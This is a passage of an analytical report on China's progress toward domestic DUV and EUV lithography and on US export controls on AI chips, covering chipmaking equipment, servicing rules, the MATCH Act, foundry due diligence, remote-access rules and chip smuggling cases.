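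CXMT has claimed to hold 2.8 terabytes of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led early development work there. Wang and colleagues argue that he brought knowledge the files lacked, such as which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to turn a laboratory design into a product. CXMT also recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Even with these people, foreign machines and generous funding from the city of Hefei, CXMT took from 2016 to 2025 to make its first annual profit.

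Recruitment is even more important for EUV. Reuters found that China offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) in a hiring drive that began in 2019. The Shenzhen team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. People familiar with the project said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

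The project is also trying to build its own know-how. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera over each desk records their work. They earn a bonus when they succeed. This is a sensible way to learn how the parts fit together, but it won't teach them how to polish the machines' mirrors.

Chinese toolmakers also learn from foreign machines inside working fabs. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that fabs often place a Chinese machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that engineers can adjust the Chinese machine until the results match. This works for etching and deposition, but nobody in China can do it for EUV because no Chinese fab has a working ASML EUV machine to compare with.

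### What optimists and sceptics expect

| Forecaster | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project | No forecast | First working chips in 2030; official target 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm chips at commercial scale in the mid-2030s | 5 nm chips at commercial scale in the late 2030s |
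| Korean experts interviewed by Jo | No forecast | Doubt a viable machine within ten years |

Much of the disagreement between the forecasts disappears once each is matched to a stage of development. The AI Futures Project points out that "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 and the AI Futures Project about the late 2030s.

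The remaining disagreement is about whether China will progress faster than ASML did. Optimists point out that China knows an EUV machine can work and which design succeeded. It can hire people who built one, steal files and buy parts through intermediaries. It also has more money and a more urgent reason to spend it. The third round of its national chip fund has about $48 billion, and Chinese fabs might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers bought only tens. AI systems can already write much of the software these machines need, and better ones could improve simulations and get more out of each experiment. ASML had no such help in the 2000s, so a forecast based on its history could be several years too late.

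Sceptics reply that ASML worked with suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss and Trumpf, and tested its machines with the best chipmakers. SMIC has less experience and may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a wafer to fail. Export controls on other equipment also make it harder to build a 5 nm line for testing an EUV machine. Chinese industry leaders seem cautious. In an early 2026 article, the heads of several chip companies and a co-founder of SMIC called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak". One target they suggested was a trial 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment, far short of volume production with EUV.

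The sceptics have the better case on optics and on how long it takes to make a machine reliable, since money and AI can't remove the need to run it on real wafers for months. But assuming China will take as long as ASML did seems too pessimistic, because ASML spent years finding out what would work and waiting for customers to commit. A reasonable guess is that Chinese DUV machines will print 7 nm chips at commercial scale between 2031 and 2035, and that Chinese EUV machines will do the same for 5 nm chips between 2034 and 2040. Both milestones could come later if Japan stopped supplying parts and photoresist.

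The next two years should help narrow these ranges. The earlier DUV dates would become more likely if SMIC or CXMT published good yields from wafers printed on Aishengna's machines, or if Aishengna delivered all 20 machines planned for 2027. For EUV, the most useful evidence would be a working chip from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028. Another, more powerful light source would be much weaker evidence unless it ran for months inside a complete machine.

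## Choosing what an export control should restrict

China may need until the late 2030s to make 5 nm chips on its own EUV machines, but it could replace foreign etching machines or service engineers much sooner. A government that wants to limit China's supply of AI chips therefore has to choose what to withhold. It can withhold the finished chips as well as what goes into making them: HBM, chipmaking machines, components for those machines, servicing and spare parts, design software, and the work of specialists.

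The two numbers that describe a stoppage in a fab, how long stocks last (S) and how long a substitute takes (R), also give a rough idea of how long a control hurts:

period of shortage = R − S

The buyer can lengthen S by stockpiling before the control starts and shorten R by investing in substitutes. The United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024. News of the plan had come out in late July, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a report from the think tank CSIS. Epoch AI expects their stock to run out in 2026, so S is about two years. If memory stops being the main limit on Huawei's output around the end of 2029, R is five years and the shortage lasts about three.

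### Seven things to withhold

The timings in this table are rough judgements and assume that all the main supplier countries take part.

| Target | Dependence it uses | When it starts to hurt | Time to replace | Who pays outside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD designs, made by TSMC | At once for new data centres | Years for equal chips; weaker ones exist now | Nvidia, AMD |
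| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | When stocks run out | About five years | Mostly South Korean memory makers |
| Machines | ASML for lithography; American and Japanese firms for most others | Slowly, as fabs try to expand or improve | A few years for etching; a decade or more for EUV | ASML, Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers |
| Components | Specialist firms in Japan, Europe and the United States | Months to years | Very uneven; longest for optics | Many smaller suppliers |
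| Servicing and parts | ASML's and Tokyo Electron's staff and warehouses | Weeks to months | Months for routine work; years for some parts | ASML, Tokyo Electron |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Little at first | Years for the newest nodes | The software companies |
| Specialists' work | Experienced foreign engineers | At once, if a plant is still learning | Short if local staff have the skill, otherwise years | The specialists and their employers |

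A ban on finished chips hurts a company soonest, but the chips it already owns keep working for years. It can also buy from Huawei or smugglers, or rent computing power abroad. The country that imposes the ban bears much of the cost. CSIS notes that Nvidia at one point expected to sell China more than a million H20s, a weakened chip designed for that market, in 2024 and earn $12 billion from them.

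HBM is a narrower target. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that it makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. The December 2024 rule did not cover memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with a type of HBM that Huawei could no longer legally buy.

Machines are harder to restrict precisely, because most of the equipment for 7 nm chips also makes 28 nm chips. The United States bans exports of the most specialised machines to all of China, and bans the others only for particular fabs or uses. SemiAnalysis has accused SMIC of buying machines for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. EUV machines don't pose this problem, because fabs need them only for advanced chips and no Chinese fab has one.

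Withholding components keeps the other controls effective for longer, because it slows the Chinese companies trying to build substitutes. Aishengna's DUV machines, for example, still need critical parts from Japan. CSIS warned in December 2024 that America's allies were not restricting sales of components to Chinese toolmakers. A ban on components would probably cost the allies much less than a ban on machines, though small parts are easier to smuggle and many have ordinary industrial uses.

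Software is probably the weakest target. Chinese designers could keep using the versions they have, with or without a valid licence. The designers would fall behind as foundries introduced new processes, but SMIC introduces them slowly.

### Whether restricting know-how lasts longer

Know-how is appealing to restrict because nobody can stockpile it or hide it in a shipping container, but a government can't take it back once people have learned it. SMIC and YMTC kept operating after their American engineers left because their own staff already knew how to run the lines.

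A ban on servicing has the same weakness. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers for most of their work in China, and that toolmakers often use subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, fabs could hire these people at higher pay, but the fabs would lose the specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for harder repairs.

Parts would be a bigger problem, because a DUV machine's laser eventually wears out and the replacement usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk suggests that a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, could supply the laser instead, and that unauthorised workshops already copy parts from leaked designs. Nobody outside RSLaser and these workshops knows how many of a lithography machine's parts they could supply.

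The law also has limited power over people. The United States can punish an American who helps SMIC without a licence, but it can do little to stop a retired ASML engineer living in Shenzhen. China recruits such people through its Qiming programme, which replaced the better-known Thousand Talents Plan, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*.

Restrictions on know-how last longer than restrictions on goods only if few people in China have the skill and they lack equipment to practise on. EUV comes close to meeting both conditions, so the ban on selling the machines also keeps out much of the knowledge of how to run them. DUV meets neither condition, so a ban on servicing DUV machines would do most damage in the first year or two, and each repair that Chinese engineers managed on their own would make the next one easier.

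### How American law reaches TSMC and ASML

Export controls normally cover goods that leave the country imposing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American controls, can also cover goods made abroad. For example, a foreign product usually needs an American licence if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value.

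The foreign direct product rule can apply even to goods that contain no American parts. In 2020, BIS used it to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei without a licence, on the grounds that TSMC makes them with American equipment. BIS has since applied the same reasoning to AI chips, and to HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to chipmaking machines. A machine can now fall under American law if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. CSIS notes that this could cover every chipmaking machine, including Chinese ones built entirely with Chinese-made chips, because Chinese fabs also use American equipment.

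A US export rule matters to a foreign company only if breaking it would hurt the company's business. TSMC needs machines, parts and service from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most of its revenue comes from North America. ASML makes light sources in San Diego and sells machines to Intel and Micron. Both companies would lose far more by defying Washington than by giving up some Chinese customers. Chinese companies that the United States has already cut off have much less to lose, and American officials do not expect them to comply.

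The United States still wants Dutch and Japanese consent, and the 2024 rule encourages it by exempting countries that apply equivalent controls. The government of an exempt country decides on exports of these machines from its own territory. The Netherlands and Japan qualify, but South Korea and Taiwan do not. ASML threatened to leave the Netherlands in early 2024, but the rule gives it less reason to do so, because its exports from other countries can still fall under American law.

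Forcing the Dutch would be risky. Cutting ASML off from American technology would be the most severe punishment, but it would also threaten the supply of EUV machines to Intel and to TSMC's fabs in Arizona. American officials also depend on the Dutch officials who control the customs posts and can inspect ASML's records. Over time, ASML could try to replace its American parts.

An allied government might order its companies to disobey American export controls. In 1982, the Reagan administration told American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months, as ChinaTalk recounts. ChinaTalk argues that chip controls are less provocative because they threaten particular companies' profits rather than Europe's energy supply. It also notes that the Dutch and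 Japanese governments have tacitly accepted American action against smuggling through other countries.

### Calculating total processing performance

American rules on AI chips depend on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that all the chip's processing units can perform together. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles the figure because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip can work with several sizes, the formula uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

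Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.7 trillion of these steps per second with 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule ignores those speeds.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a trained AI model, but TPP does not measure it. BIS therefore set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth when it relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026. The next table applies both limits to figures published by the chips' makers.

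| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits (21,000 and 6,500)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but moves data faster, so it is poor for training large models but fairly good for running them.

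### From October 2022 to April 2026

The October 2022 rules restricted advanced AI chips, equipment for Chinese fabs that made advanced chips, and the help that American citizens and residents gave those fabs. The chip rule covered only processors that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for one of its models.

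In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It set lower limits for chips with high performance density (TPP divided by die area) to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small, efficient chips. One of these lower limits started at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below it, at 2,368.

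The December 2024 package added controls on HBM, the machines that make its vertical connections, and more of the equipment that SMIC uses for multiple patterning. It put 140 more organisations on the Entity List but left out CXMT, China's best hope of making its own HBM. CSIS attributes the omission to the money at stake. CXMT had nearly tripled its capacity in two years, which meant huge orders for foreign toolmakers. According to an unconfirmed trade report, Japan's government argued strongly against listing it.

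The second Trump administration began by requiring a licence for the H20, then approved sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026, it moved on to the H200. Where BIS used to presume that it would refuse a licence, it now decides case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- The seller must show that the order will not delay American customers or take foundry capacity from them.
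- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before each shipment.

The volume limit still allows large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Measured by TPP, those 500,000 chips would have more than half the computing power of all the AI processors Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

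The testing condition also lets the government collect money. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and that same week the White House introduced a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for American data centres and several other domestic uses. An import tariff may be a legally safer way to collect a similar payment to the 15% share of H20 sales, which had raised doubts because the Constitution forbids export taxes.

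Three months later, in April 2026, BIS tightened controls on machines by sending letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, telling them to stop shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. Such letters let BIS impose a licence requirement without writing a new rule. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) reports that Hua Hong was aiming to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year and that Huawei planned to move some AI chip production there. Lam Research had earned about 35% of its revenue in China and Applied Materials about 30%, so the cost to them could be large. Hua Hong may be able to buy similar machines from Chinese or other foreign suppliers.

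The January and April decisions are consistent if Washington wants China to buy American chips instead of making its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Critics reply that the sales meet demand that Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet themselves.

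The policy also relies on Beijing letting Chinese companies become dependent on Nvidia. In 2024, Beijing reportedly told them to buy fewer Nvidia chips, and it raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington approved its sale in 2025. China seems likely to use American chips while it needs them and still support Huawei. The sales would then give China computing power without greatly slowing its chipmakers.

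### The proposed ban on servicing

American companies need a licence to service machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so under Dutch and Japanese rules. Congress is trying to close this gap with the MATCH Act. The original version, introduced on 2 April 2026, would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese companies for special restrictions. It gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

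The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require officials to list key machines and fabs within 90 days and give allies 240 days to act. If any ally did not, the United States would require a licence for all servicing of covered equipment in those fabs. It would also claim authority over foreign machines with any controlled American content, instead of applying the usual 25% threshold. The act would expire after five years.

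An eight-month deadline would give Chinese fabs time to stockpile spare parts. The bill's drafters evidently saw this danger, because the bill would require officials seeking a 60-day extension to report what they were doing to prevent stockpiling.

By December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes a softened version of the act. They quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who says the act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced machines that China can buy now. Their article does not mention servicing, so it is unclear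 how much of the April text's ban on servicing remains. The defence bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House could vote on the bill within days, but it is not yet law.

The Dutch government opposes the act and says that it should decide what Dutch companies export. Its trade minister planned talks in Washington that same week, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that an earlier version of the act put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. American toolmakers feel they have borne the cost of the controls while foreign rivals kept their Chinese service business. ChinaTalk says such business can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income.

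### China's chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can exploit its position in a global network. Networks of trade, finance and communication tend to concentrate on a few hubs that everyone else needs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also cut rivals off from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

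One example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and a decision by the European Union. The United States is in a similar position with TSMC and ASML. It has some legal authority over both, but they are based in other countries, so its controls work much better when those countries cooperate.

Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about American power, but their idea also fits China's hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. China refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Within weeks, some carmakers had to stop production. In May, BIS told the makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement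 in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

China gained from this exchange partly because its control did damage sooner. A car factory has to stop without magnets, while a Chinese chip designer can keep working with last year's software. To end a shortage that was closing factories, Washington gave up a control that would have taken years to reach its full effect.

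That October, China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Beijing suspended the rule the next month under a trade truce, so nobody knows how well China could have enforced it. Foreign companies that need Chinese magnets would have had a strong reason to comply, just as TSMC obeys American rules because it needs American machines.

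China's newest proposal is weaker by this test. In October 2026, Beijing published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A foreign company that lost access to a Chinese model could usually switch to an American one, so China has no chokepoint there. The controls might still help Beijing keep know-how in China.

Using a chokepoint also gives the countries it targets a reason to work around it. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. China is likewise trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. Other countries could probably build enough rare earth magnet plants within several years, whereas China may need a decade or more to replace EUV machines. The United States and its allies therefore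 have the advantage in a long dispute, provided they can tolerate the early shortages.

A ban on servicing might reduce China's output of advanced chips, but it could lead Beijing to restrict magnets again. The MATCH Act would make it harder for an American president to settle such a dispute by relaxing controls on machines. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in this, because American negotiators could tell Beijing that the decision was out of their hands. The Netherlands has more reason to worry about retaliation, because ASML's machines need magnets and the dispute over Nexperia showed how quickly a Chinese export ban can hurt European carmakers.

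## Enforcing chip controls and recognising leaks

A ban on selling AI chips to certain companies works only if officials can tell who is really getting the chips. They need to know who designed a chip, which customer the foundry made it for, who bought the finished product, where it is and who uses it, including anyone who uses it over the internet from another country.

| What officials need to know | Who could tell them | How hard it is to check |
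|---|---|---|
| Who designed the chip | The foundry's customer | Easy for Nvidia or Apple, hard for an unknown company |
| Who ordered it | TSMC or another foundry | Easy, unless the customer is a front |
| Who bought it | Nvidia, AMD, server makers, distributors | Easy for the first sale, harder after each resale |
| Where it is | The data centre's operator | Hard without visits |
| Who uses it remotely | The cloud company | Use is easy to measure, but the real user can be hard to identify |

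The concentration of chipmaking helps mainly with the first two. Only a few foundries can make advanced AI chips, and each knows how many wafers it has processed for every customer. Even TSMC has only a few hundred customers, so officials can look closely at the unfamiliar ones. But once a chip leaves the packaging plant, it may pass through server makers, distributors and data centres in several countries, and no company sees the whole route.

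Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud companies already measure each customer's remote use of chips for billing and can cut a customer off at once. But people linked to China have reportedly hidden their identities by renting computing power through intermediaries.

### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

In 2020, American rules stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which alerted the US Commerce Department. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

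Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had received them all. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors before packaging losses, more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2025.

TSMC had good reason to be suspicious, based on its own records. Each die measured about 665 square millimetres, and few chips other than AI accelerators and large server processors are that big. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so two million dies would have taken at least 25,000 wafers. But Sophgo was not on the Entity List, and TSMC could legally make chips for it if the chips stayed below the American performance limits.

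In November 2024, the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers. The department added Sophgo to the Entity List two months later. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales.

### Making foundries presume the worst

Under the older rules, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Huawei's die probably had fewer transistors than that. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made at 7 nm, has 54 billion on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, Huawei's 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion. A bare die also has no HBM attached.

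The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, acknowledges that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limits. It adds that a contract may bar the foundry from analysing a customer's design, and that the customer may have the die packaged elsewhere into a more powerful product.

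The rule, which BIS published in January 2025, therefore makes foundries and packaging companies presume that any logic chip at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption in three ways:

- The designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved, or has temporary "authorised" status. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek.
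- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the process node and the transistor count because a customer can't easily lie about them. The foundry knows which process it used and can check the count with the packager. Foundries must also report every quarter on their authorised designers and fill in a form about warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be paying too much or who names a freight company as the final destination. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because there are so few of them.

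Authorised status is open to designers from Taiwan and most American allies, but it was due to become harder to keep in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. BIS expected to approve about 20 more designers in the extra eight months. Approval is evidently slow, and a small company may miss a product cycle while it waits.

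### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

In late 2023, the United States began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in Malaysia. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rewrote these requirements as part of a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, that decision created an opening for sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

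BIS addressed the problem on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who thought hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap in about a year. This estimate is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed person and because Nvidia said the government had already told it by letter to get licences for such sales. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

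Some officials denied there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). They have a legal argument, since BIS never formally withdrew the 2023 requirement. But an enforcer should care more about what sellers believed, and a year of uncertainty may have led some to ship chips without licences.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argued that the guidance left another gap open because foundries no longer had to check carefully whether a customer was a shell company for a Chinese buyer. The foundry rule still existed, but it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Without that requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was restricted and still ship it to many countries without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House also pressed the administration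 to enforce the foundry checks.

### The November 2026 rule

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The text of the rule, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes four main changes.

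Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports.

Second, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule attaches the condition to the export of the chip instead of treating the rental as an export.

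Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the condition still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre in Thailand starts with Thai customers and later switches to Chinese ones, it may need a licence when it switches. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. Systems that recommend products or posts for shops and social media are exempt.

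Third, for designers from China, Russia, the five newly listed countries and some others, foundries can no longer overcome the presumption with their own transistor count or an approved packager's. The only way left is for the designer to be approved. BIS doesn't accept Chinese companies as approved designers, so their chips at 16 nm and below now generally need a licence. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the aim as stopping Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit.

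Finally, the rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that determine how they behave, and capped chip purchases in much of the world. One of its schemes would have let a company buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced processors through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

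### What 12 million TPP can do

The rule sets the limit for "significant" computing power at 12 million TPP, the regulatory measure of processing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre can provide Chinese companies with about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, before it needs a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

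DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of processor time to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. With 760 H800s, the training would have taken about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company could train a model like V3 without exceeding the limit, though much more slowly than DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips.

A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train the largest models. At 40% of their top speed, the chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take these chips more than 50 years. The cluster is more useful for adapting existing models, running experiments or serving a moderate number of users.

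A company could also try to spread its work over several providers. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted said the limit might have to be ten times lower to catch a project that could run on ten separate clusters. Splitting is easy for experiments and for running finished models, but training one large model this way is harder because the clusters have to exchange huge amounts of data. If they do so over a fast network, they may count as linked.

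### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, press reports and sellers' claims.

Court cases give a minimum estimate of the scale of chip smuggling. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, but not the company itself. The case concerns $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia, some of which the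 defendants allegedly diverted to China.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it of sending Nvidia chips on to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
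| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; American agents and Singapore police inspect the company |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation |
| November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. A headline shown with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts related chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. Both figures come from the press. The Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing in its statement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens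 AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Renting Megaspeed's chips to Chinese companies broke no American export rule before November 2026, but moving them to China without a licence would have.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had acted too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a clash with China. If so, the delay was political, and better information about the chips would not have helped.

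BIS is small for its task. It has roughly 600 employees, who also handle aircraft parts, chemicals and every other product with both civilian and military uses. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million for 2026, which is less than a tenth of the sales in the Super Micro case. The Center for a New American Security found that a single BIS officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. The November rule will add licence applications from five more countries and from data centres around the world.

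With so few staff, BIS relies on penalties to deter companies it can't inspect. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments to SMIC. But Bosch's penalty was $36 million, only half the value of its prohibited sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*). Neither case involved AI chips. If officials caught one illegal sale in ten, fines at Bosch's rate would cost sellers on average 5% of what they sold, and fines at the maximum rate, which Applied Materials paid, would cost them 20%. A seller with a large profit margin might accept either, so prison sentences and the loss of access to American technology probably deter more.

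### Signs of a leak

Some leaks are visible without inside information, though each sign can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A banned company's product contains a foreign die or memory | The company bought the part legally before the ban |
| A company ships more processors than its known suppliers could support | Outsiders have underestimated the suppliers' output |
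| A little-known company orders very large dies in large numbers | It is a start-up with a major customer |
| A buyer's data centres lack the power to run the chips it bought | New buildings are waiting for a grid connection |
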